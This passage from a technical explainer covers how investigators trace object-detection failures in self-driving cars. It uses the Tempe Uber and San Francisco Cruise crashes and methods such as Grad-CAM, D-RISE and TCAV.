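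Investigators can check the rerun against whatever the car logged. If the boxes, scores and tracks match, they can place some trust in the values that exist only in the rerun. A mismatch may come from a timing fault that occurs only on the car's own hardware, which would itself be a finding. Repeating the rerun several times would also show which results are stable.

A rerun cannot show what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. If a modified version of the software braked a second earlier, the recorded images would no longer match the car's position from the next frame on. Finding out what would have happened requires a simulation, which adds its own assumptions.

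### Tempe: the pedestrian whose history kept disappearing

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and used it to build a timeline, which the NTSB published in its final report, HAR-19/03. The table leaves out entries that concern only the SUV's own movements.

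| Seconds to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
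| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane; fully in its path |

The system detected the woman early and kept detecting her until the crash, but it never predicted that she would cross. It forecast an object's path from the object's previous positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" received no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

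Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the tracking history. For instance, 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar classification changed from "other" to "vehicle". The system had been tracking the woman for over a second, but it treated her as an object with no history and predicted that she would stay still. At 3.9 seconds the class was unchanged, so the system had a little history to use, and it predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane. Then the class changed again. The prediction therefore switched between a stationary object and one moving parallel to the SUV, while the woman was walking towards the SUV's lane.

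The SUV had enough room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. By the formula used earlier, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 50 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time.

The planner also failed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the object on the right, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency. The operator, who had been looking down, received no alert during that second. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the system also began to slow the SUV gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

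The log records that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible on the forward cameras' video only about two seconds before. Someone with only the video might have concluded that no system could have reacted much earlier.

Uber and Volvo each simulated what other software would have done. Uber ran its September 2018 version, which keeps an object's history when the class changes, and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and prevented the crash. But Uber had also changed how the system treated people outside crosswalks and how it braked in emergencies, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo's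 simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Volvo's software would have recognised the pedestrian that night.

Uber supplied the data and also took part in the investigation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual report behind the timeline, lists three people in the group for this part of the case, the board's investigator and one representative each from Uber and Volvo. This gave the board access to people who understood the system but also made it dependent on them.

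### San Francisco: the wrong side of the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review in a regulatory filing, as an attachment to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators.

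Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise reviewing the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's viewing tool. They found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. That collision happened 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car had checked whether either would enter its path, but not whether they might hit each other.

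Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead, though it was no longer tracking a person there. By then, braking could slow the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

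After the impact, the collision software used the object's most recent track to estimate where on the car the contact had occurred. The lidar sensors that fed this software had only the woman's raised leg in view, and the resulting track put her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car moved off again. It stopped only after one of its rear wheels had turned at a different speed from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

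Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian played no part in the dragging. The collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so recovering the label "pedestrian" would not have changed the response. The error in her position did matter. An auditor who started by investigating why the network had lost the pedestrian label would have been studying the wrong failure, at least for the dragging.

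Exponent's conclusions about the first impact are less convincing. It calculated that the car needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the woman, which is also when she landed in its lane, so a car that waited for her to land had no margin. But Exponent also suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which leave about two seconds between that event and the last chance to brake. The summary of Exponent's review also contains a timing error. There, the Nissan's brake lights come on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her, but in the main text they come on 0.1 seconds after she came off it, about 1.7 seconds later.

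Outsiders can't check much of this. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and says it cannot guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the firm is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted. Even the titles of two sections are redacted. Those sections probably describe how the Cruise car interpreted the scene before and after it hit the woman, judging by the partly readable matching section on the Nissan's collision. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had to piece events together from different parts of the published reports to draw engineering lessons from them.

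On the day after the crash, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but connection problems interfered in several of the meetings. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff intended to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about.

### Finding where an object was lost

An object can disappear at any of seven points between the camera and the brakes, and each leaves a different trace.

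| Where the object was lost | What the data contain |
|---|---|
| Never proposed | No candidate box covers the object well enough |
| Badly placed | A candidate box covered it, but the detector's adjustments moved the box off it |
| Wrongly classified | A well-placed box has a passing score, but for another class |
| Scored below threshold | A well-placed box has too low a score for every class |
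| Removed as a duplicate | A well-placed box with the right class and a passing score exists before the clean-up step but not after it |
| Dropped by the tracker | The detector outputs the object, but no track has the right position and speed |
| Ignored by the planner | The planner receives the object but plans a path through it or too close to it |

Working backwards from the planner is quickest. Suppose the stopped car is missing from the planner's input. The investigator checks the tracker, which has no track for it, then the detector's final output, which has no box, and then the boxes from before the clean-up step. If one of those boxes fits the car well and scored 0.55 for "car" against a threshold of 0.6, the threshold removed it. If the threshold was 0.5, the box passed and the clean-up step must have deleted it. The investigator has to repeat this for each frame, because an object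 can be lost at different stages in different frames. In Tempe, the tracking history was the main problem until 1.5 seconds before impact, and the delay in braking came after that.

Playback is often sufficient for the last two rows of the table, since a car may log its tracks and plans. The other rows usually require a rerun, because a detector produces too many candidate boxes for a car to store them all.

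*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) automated this search inside the detector. It counts a box as fitting if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. For each missed object, the algorithm checks whether any adjusted box fits and, if one does, checks its scores. A passing score for the right class means that the clean-up step deleted a correct detection, and a passing score only for another class means that the detector misclassified the object. If no class passes, the detector classified the object as background. If no adjusted box fits, the algorithm checks the original candidates to see whether the detector ever proposed the object.

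They applied this to two well-known detectors. Faster R-CNN first narrows an image down to about 1,000 candidate regions and then classifies them, while RetinaNet classifies more than 160,000 boxes directly. COCO is a standard collection of everyday photographs, and ExDark contains photographs taken in low light, including some of cars, buses and people. The detectors missed between 28% and 33% of the objects in these collections, for the following reasons:

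| Share of missed objects | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Badly placed | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Taken for background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Removed as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

In most cases, the detector put a box in the right place but scored it too low. Faster R-CNN's first stage had marked these regions as likely objects before its second stage rejected them. An auditor who saw only the final output could easily blame the wrong component. A tool that sorts errors by output alone attributed about 40% of the misses to poor placement, but the classifier caused most of those. In one example, the clean-up step deleted a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score.

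These shares may not hold for a commercial vehicle. On images from robots in underground tunnels, the detectors took 83–95% of the missed objects for background. On images of household objects that a person was rotating in front of a robot, the most common failure was choosing the wrong class. Miller and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a detector will fail in the field for the same reasons as on a benchmark. They used a score threshold of 0.3, so "taken for background" includes every object that scored lower, even a car that scored 0.29. The 0.5 requirement for fit is also a problem for road safety, since a box that covers only part of a stopped car may still be enough to trigger braking.

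The method also depends on the type of detector. Miller and colleagues left newer transformer-based designs to future work. For DETR, which lacks the clean-up step, the row for duplicates would disappear, and an auditor would have to define "never proposed" differently.

### What the log cannot explain

A log can sometimes show a physical reason for a failure. In San Francisco, the collision software misjudged the pedestrian's location because the lidars had little of her in view, an explanation that doesn't require looking inside a network. But a wide-angle camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car finally stopped. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, and the published review doesn't explain why.

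The NTSB's Tempe report attributes both the wrong class and the wrong path to the woman crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's design did not take into account. This explains the path well, since the system assigned no explicit goal to people outside crosswalks. It explains the class less well. According to the same report, the system could predict a crossing for someone outside a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so it must have been able to recognise pedestrians there. The timeline records each change of class to a tenth of a second, but it doesn't show whether the bicycle, the woman's side-on position or something else made the lidar data look like a vehicle. To find out, someone would have to remove the bicycle from the data and run the classifier again.

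## Mapping which parts of the image a detection depended on

Removing the bicycle from the Tempe data and rerunning Uber's classifier would test whether its output depended on the bicycle. An attribution map estimates how much a detection depended on each region of an image, and an auditor can make one before suspecting any particular object. If the map for the stopped car that scored 0.55 is brightest around its hazard lights, the auditor can next test whether the lights affected the score.

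### Tracing a score back through the network

Attribution methods that use the network's weights mostly rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed very slightly.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes gradients at a layer deep inside the network. Such a layer contains many feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and then adds the weighted maps together:

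αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score being explained, such as the score for "car", and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of the k-th feature map at row i and column j. The term ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to that value. Z is the number of positions in the grid, so αₖ is the average gradient for the k-th feature map. L is the final attribution map. If a stronger response in a feature map would raise the car score, αₖ is positive, and the places where that feature map is active become bright in L.

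The second formula sets negative totals to zero, which hides any region that counted against the class. That region may be the most interesting one to someone investigating a miss. *BSED* (2023) keeps negative contributions by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the contributors. An auditor could then tell whether the detector missed a car because there was too little evidence for it or because a particular region lowered its score.

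Gradients also have a problem with high scores. When a score is close to its maximum, small changes barely affect it, so even essential pixels can have gradients near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists this problem as saturation. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, reduces it by fading the image in from a baseline, often a black image, and adding up the gradients along the way:

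IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In this formula, x is the image, b is the baseline, and xᵢ and bᵢ are their values at pixel i. F is the score as a function of the image, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. IGᵢ is the contribution of pixel i. The contributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(b). If the stopped car's candidate box scores 0.55 on the real image and 0.05 on the black baseline, the contributions add up to 0.50.

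The choice of baseline matters a great deal at night. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a contribution of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the map will therefore show almost no contribution from the unlit rear of a dark car, even if the detector relied on it heavily. An auditor who receives such a map should ask which baseline the manufacturer used and request a second map with a different one.

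### From one score to a set of boxes

Both formulas explain a single number. This suits a classifier, which outputs one score per class for the whole image, but a detector may produce thousands of candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class. To use Grad-CAM on a detector, the auditor has to choose which of these numbers to use as y.

A Grad-CAM map computed from the car score of one candidate box can still highlight other cars. Grad-CAM applies the same weight αₖ across a feature map's entire grid, so a feature map that responds to rear windows becomes bright on every car in view. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found the same problem with YOLOv3, a common detector, when a Grad-CAM map for one person in a group also highlighted the others.

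Explaining the class score also leaves the position of the box unexplained. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) identifies this limitation in LIME and RISE, two masking methods designed for classifiers. The position matters because a misplaced box can make a planner misjudge the distance to a stopped car. To explain it, *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, computes a separate gradient map for each coordinate of the box.

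### D-RISE, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues adapted RISE into D-RISE, which explains the class and the position together and works on almost any detector:

1. Choose a target, meaning a box and a class. For the stopped car, this is its box with the class "car".
2. Generate random masks. Each starts as a small grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. The software enlarges the grid, softens its edges and shifts it by a random amount.
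3. Run the detector on each masked image and collect all its candidate boxes.
4. Score how similar each candidate is to the target, and keep the highest score for each mask.
5. Multiply each mask by its score and add the results together.

The similarity in step 4 is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. Overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine between the candidate's list of class probabilities and the target's list, which has a 1 for "car" and a 0 for everything else. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any class, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't produce one. Because the numbers are multiplied, a low value for any of them makes the similarity low.

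Suppose the masks divide the image into only four quarters. The stopped car is mostly in the bottom left, with part of it in the bottom right. Four masks might produce these results:

| Visible quarters | Overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, top right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Bottom left, bottom right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Top left, bottom left | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
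| Top right, bottom right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Each quarter is visible in two masks, so its value on the map is the average of two scores. The bottom left gets (0.54 + 0.36)/2 = 0.45 and the bottom right gets (0.54 + 0.06)/2 = 0.30. The top left gets 0.19 and the top right 0.04. (The original method adds the scores without dividing, which changes only the scale here.)

The top left contains only sky, but it gets 0.19 because it happened to be visible together with most of the car. With thousands of masks, such coincidences largely even out. An irrelevant region then scores near the average of all the masks, which is above zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

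For a real image, Petsiuk and colleagues ran the detector 5,000 times, once per mask. This took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor, and one set of runs can be used to explain every object in the image. The brightest point of the map fell inside the object's box for 97% of YOLOv3's detections, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. But this measure assumes the detector relied on the object, so an accurate map would score poorly if the detector relied on the surroundings.

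D-RISE doesn't need the model's weights because it uses only input images and output boxes. A manufacturer that runs the masked images for an auditor would have to return the candidates from before the detection threshold is applied. Otherwise, the auditor couldn't distinguish a mask that lowers the car's score from 0.62 to 0.58 from one that lowers it to zero, because the car would be missing from the output in both cases.

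The class similarity is a cosine, so it compares the relative sizes of the class probabilities and ignores their overall level. A candidate with 0.13 for "car" and almost nothing for other classes would score nearly 1 against a confident "car" detection. If the detector has no objectness score, the map could miss much of a drop in confidence, which is a weakness in an audit. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, multiply the overlap by the confidence score, which better suits a dispute about a threshold.

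They also replace random masks with a search. Their software divides the image into about 100 patches and builds up a set of them, each time adding the patch that does most to restore the detection when the set is visible and to destroy it when the set is hidden. That takes 10,100 detector runs, two for each of 5,050 possible additions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to about 2,850 runs for detected objects by discarding unpromising patches early.

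The same approach works on other sensors. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe lidar heat maps that researchers made by systematically removing points and checking how the output changed. Someone with Uber's classifier could have used this method to find which lidar points led it to classify the woman in Tempe as a vehicle.

### Explaining a missed detection

If the detector missed the stopped car, there is no detection to explain, so the auditor has to set the target by hand, drawing a box around the car and labelling it "car". D-RISE then shows which regions, when left visible, brought the detector's candidates closest to that target. The map shows what would have supported a detection, but it doesn't explain why the detector missed the car.

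Petsiuk and colleagues describe a backpack that a detector missed. The map highlighted its straps, so the detector had learned to associate straps with backpacks. The researchers suggest that such failures probably happen later, for example when the clean-up step removes duplicates. A map that highlights nothing relevant would suggest that the detector had never learned the necessary features.

The first of these readings goes too far. In *DExT*'s example of a missed motorcycle, the map highlights the tank and the right throttle, but the motorcycle scored only 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5. The detector had responded to the right parts, but too weakly to report a motorcycle. An auditor should check the candidate boxes and their scores before making a map, because they show whether the score was too low or the clean-up step deleted the box, which a map cannot show.

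With access to the network's internals, *DExT* explains a missed object by starting from the candidate box closest to it. This example also contradicts Petsiuk and colleagues' claim that gradient methods cannot explain missed objects because they have nothing to start from. Their claim is true for someone who sees only the final boxes.

The colours can mislead because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is the brightest. A map for a car that scored no higher than 0.02 under any mask can look as vivid as one for a car that scored 0.9, so the auditor needs the scores as well as the map.

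Chen and colleagues devised a more demanding test for missed objects. They show the detector only the highest-ranked regions, then add more step by step and check whether it finds the object with a score above its normal threshold. Gu and colleagues report the results for Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt. They used COCO photographs and objects from rare categories in another collection, LVIS.

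| Method | Runs per COCO object | Missed objects recovered, COCO | Missed objects recovered, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Not given | 16% | 5% |
| Random masks | 5,000 | 27% | 19% |
| Full search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 41% | 30% |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,160 | 44% | 25% |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 428 | 34% | 17% |

If the detector finds a missed car once the rest of the image is hidden, something in the hidden part was probably lowering the score. Such a recovery is better evidence than a bright patch on a heat map. But the search methods try hundreds or thousands of partial images and select them by nearly the same score that decides success, so some recoveries may be flukes that depend on an odd-looking cut-out. An auditor could check by removing only the suspected region from an otherwise natural image. Even the best method failed to recover more than half of the missed objects.

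### What maps have revealed

Maps have been most convincing when used to show that detectors rely on context. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for all the sinks a detector had found. The area above the sink was bright because the detector used the tap as a clue, even though the tap was outside the labelled box.

The researchers then tested whether D-RISE's maps could reveal a clue they had planted. They put a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on them. On images without dots, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved the dot onto an empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner. These results are good evidence that D-RISE can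 expose a strong local shortcut, although the researchers already knew what to look for.

In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), Zarei, Jutras and colleagues at MITRE looked for causes of missed cars without planting one in advance. They kept a car's pixels unchanged and used an image generator to replace its surroundings, steering the generator towards scenes that would fool the detector. About 6.6% of the generated images caused some kind of error. Among 46 images with a missed car, the Grad-CAM map was focused on the road in 67%.

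The maps don't establish that the detector missed the cars because it relied on the road. The paper has no matching count for images in which the detector found and correctly classified the car, and the road may be just as bright in the maps for those images. The road was the focus even more often, at 75%, when the detector found the car but gave it the wrong class. The paper also doesn't specify which score the maps explain when there is no detection.

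Zarei and colleagues also gave the maps to GPT-4o and asked what might have misled the detector. Its captions described the images and maps accurately 99% of the time. But for car images without any error, it correctly avoided reporting a given type of error only 17% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to omit an answer if it found no evidence. A person who already knows that the car crashed may be just as quick to find a suspicious patch in an ordinary map.

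Commercial vehicles usually have several cameras. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) extends saliency maps to these multi-camera systems. Its detector takes six camera images and outputs three-dimensional boxes. The detector starts with a set of queries, which are lists of numbers that can each come to represent one object. In each of six layers, the network calculates an attention weight for each part of each image, and every query draws information from all six images in proportion to these weights. The map for a pedestrian shows the weights for the query that came to represent that pedestrian.

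Different layers focused on different parts of the same object, and for pedestrians they focused mainly on the lower torso and legs. A map from the last layer alone would therefore show only part of the object. The researchers got better maps by taking the highest weight across all layers, or by multiplying the weights by their gradients, as in Grad-CAM. In a deletion test, hiding the regions that ranked highest in these two maps lowered the detector's performance most.

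Beemelmanns and colleagues make maps only for objects that pass the detection threshold, so a stopped car that scored 0.55 against a threshold of 0.6 would not get a map. This seems easy to change, since the network calculates attention weights for every query and the published algorithm just skips the low-scoring ones. The auditor would still have to work out which query came closest to the missed car.

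Attention weights also show where information came from, but not whether it affected the result. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this on PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and ran the planner again. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then checked whether attention weights identified the same objects.

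On a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, attention identified it 98% of the time. With two relevant objects on a multi-lane road, it identified only 49% of them. Attention also produced many false positives. On the single-lane road, when it singled out one object, that object was relevant in only 28% of cases, even at the strictest setting. The planner tends to give high attention to the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not it affects the plan. The 2 m/s cut-off, chosen to exclude random variation, is rather coarse and may make attention look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, a map that highlights the stopped car would be weak evidence that the car affected the plan. Removing the car and rerunning the planner is a much better test.

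### Maps as a warning signal

Some researchers have used maps to predict failures rather than explain them. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors a small network that steers a simulated car from camera images. It makes a gradient map for every frame and reduces it to one number, such as how much the map has changed since the previous frame. It raises an alarm when that number is unusually high compared with normal driving in sunshine. The researchers tested it on 349 failures, which they caused with bad weather or by damaging the network. The best version predicted 99% of the failures up to three seconds ahead, but only 44% of its alarms were correct.

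*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later tested ThirdEye on 265 failures in the same simulator, with less favourable results. ThirdEye predicted 88% of the failures, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Disagreement between five separately trained copies of the steering network predicted 94%, with 78% of alarms correct. Attribution maps do change before a failure, but they are not the best way to predict one.

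Newer monitors mostly use the detector's internal activity directly instead of a map. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor to recognise frames in which a driving system's detector has missed at least one object. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects images where the two diverge. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, up from 64.3% before the rejections. If a vehicle stored these monitors' warnings, they could help an investigator choose which frames to examine, though they would not explain what went wrong.

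### What a map leaves out

If the map highlights the stopped car's hazard lights, the network could have been responding to the colour orange, a light source or the corner of a vehicle, and each would lead to different failures on the road. Maps for individual learned features can narrow down the possibilities, but they require access to the network's weights and some idea of what each feature represents.

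Hiding one region at a time cannot isolate the effects of weather and lighting, because they can affect the whole image. Fog, for example, lowers contrast throughout. Zarei and colleagues instead compared images with one another and noticed that missed cars were common in low-contrast images with fog or rain.

Darkness also interferes with the masks. D-RISE hides a region by turning it black, which changes very little if the region is a dark car at night. The map may be dim on the car even if the detection depended heavily on the car's outline. Filling the hidden regions with grey avoids this, but it puts pale patches into a night scene, and the detector's training images may have contained nothing like them. If the two fills produce very different maps, the auditor should not rely on either.

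Attribution maps are worst at showing the effect of something absent. If the stopped car's taillights were off, hiding them would barely change the score, so the map would give them little importance. But the detector might have scored the car at 0.9 if they had been on. A map of a single frame would be of little help in answering NHTSA's Request 11 to Ford. It can show something about lights that were on, very little about lights that were off or the ambient light, and nothing about closing speed.

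## Finding which learned features drove the output

To find out what a network recognised in the region an attribution map highlights, an auditor has to examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for an image. This requires the network's weights and usually thousands of driving scenes to compare with the crash frame.

### Testing for a chosen concept

An auditor who already suspects the hazard lights can use TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it to test whether a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. For hazard lights, it would work like this:

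1. Collect images of cars with their hazard lights flashing, and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the hazard-light images.
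4. For many images of cars, calculate how the car score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

The formula for step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the chosen layer's activations for image x, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the car score, and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is positive. If hazard lights would raise the car score in 150 of 200 images, the TCAV score is 0.75.

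Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard any concept whose TCAV scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. They applied the method to two image classifiers and confirmed that the concept "red" mattered for the class "fire engine". An auditor who found the same in a vehicle's detector would have reason to count how often it misses yellow or white fire engines.

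The TCAV score ignores the size of each effect, so a score of 0.75 could come from 150 tiny increases. The example images can also contain more than the intended concept. If most of the hazard-light photographs were taken at night, the vector may partly represent darkness. Kim and colleagues also describe a version of the vector that separates two related concepts, which suggests addressing this problem by using photographs of the same cars with their hazard lights on and off.

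The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues printed captions on training images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested the trained networks on images without captions to see whether each relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at attribution maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

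The right layer to test depends on both the concept and the network's design, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Kim and colleagues, for example, could detect colours throughout the network but objects mainly in later layers. *FastCAV* (2025) states that if a linear classifier cannot separate the concept images from random ones, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer. Successful separation shows only that the information is present, and TCAV needs step 4 because the network may never use it.

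Knowing only that the learned features contain some information can still help locate a failure. Many driving systems combine their sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a grid of learned features seen from above. *BEVLM* (2026) tests such grids with simple linear classifiers. To check whether the grid contains information about a car in the front-left camera's view, it gives a car classifier only the features from that area. It compares the result with guesses based on the object class alone, because "yes" is often the right answer for cars in traffic. If a classifier like this found a stopped car in the grid but the system's object list didn't include it, the system would have lost the car after building the grid.

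An auditor who chooses concepts by hand will miss any they didn't think of. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice. The method lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a bird, and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. For each attribute, it calculates a concept vector by subtracting the average activations for other attributes from the average for that one. It then maps where each concept is both present and relevant to the class, and measures how far the class probability falls when it hides that region.

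ConEx seems poorly suited to finding shortcuts outside the object, because it selects attributes partly by how well they cover the object. If a network relied on the road surface to recognise cars, ConEx might never select the road as a concept. Elisha and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, dogs and everyday objects, with classifiers, not detectors. Its maps also work only for convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers in many current driving models.

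### Tracing relevance through a detector

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for detectors that doesn't require a list of concepts. The method treats each channel in a layer (one of the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses) as a separate concept and calculates how much it contributed to one bounding box.

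The method starts with the class score of the chosen box, which it calls relevance, and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

In this formula, Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. At any layer, the software can keep only one channel's relevance and continue passing it back to the pixels. The stopped car would then have one map for a channel that responds to orange and another for a channel that responds to vehicle corners.

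Dreyer and colleagues name a channel by looking at the images in which it was most relevant rather than most active, because a channel can be highly active due to some other object in the picture. They also switched channels off one by one in two common detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. The class score fell faster when they started with the most relevant channels than when they started with the most active ones.

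They then calculated what share of each channel's relevance lay outside the object's box. Channels with a high share respond to context. For example, YOLOv6 detected a frisbee partly with channels that respond to dogs. When the researchers edited the dog out of the photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. But when they switched off the dog channels in photographs that contained both a dog and a frisbee, the frisbee's raw score (before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1) fell by only about 6%. The single photograph seems to exaggerate the general effect, perhaps because that frisbee's score was already close to the detection threshold or because the editing changed more than the dog.

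Such shortcuts may come from imbalances in the training data. A person appears in 97% of the training images with a surfboard, but only 5% of the images with a person contain a surfboard. Switching off the "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off the "surfboard" channels affected person detections. A road auditor could look for similar imbalances. If nearly all the stopped cars in the training data were in traffic queues, the auditor could test the model on a single stopped car on an otherwise empty road.

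The number of channels to examine varies with the detector. Depending on the rule for passing relevance back, 18–23% of YOLOv6's channels account for 80% of the relevance, compared with 35–53% of YOLOv5's. Channel names also don't transfer between object classes. The detector used one channel, which responded to the texture of waves, for the water around boats but also for blankets and feathers.

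### Separating sensors and comparing simulators

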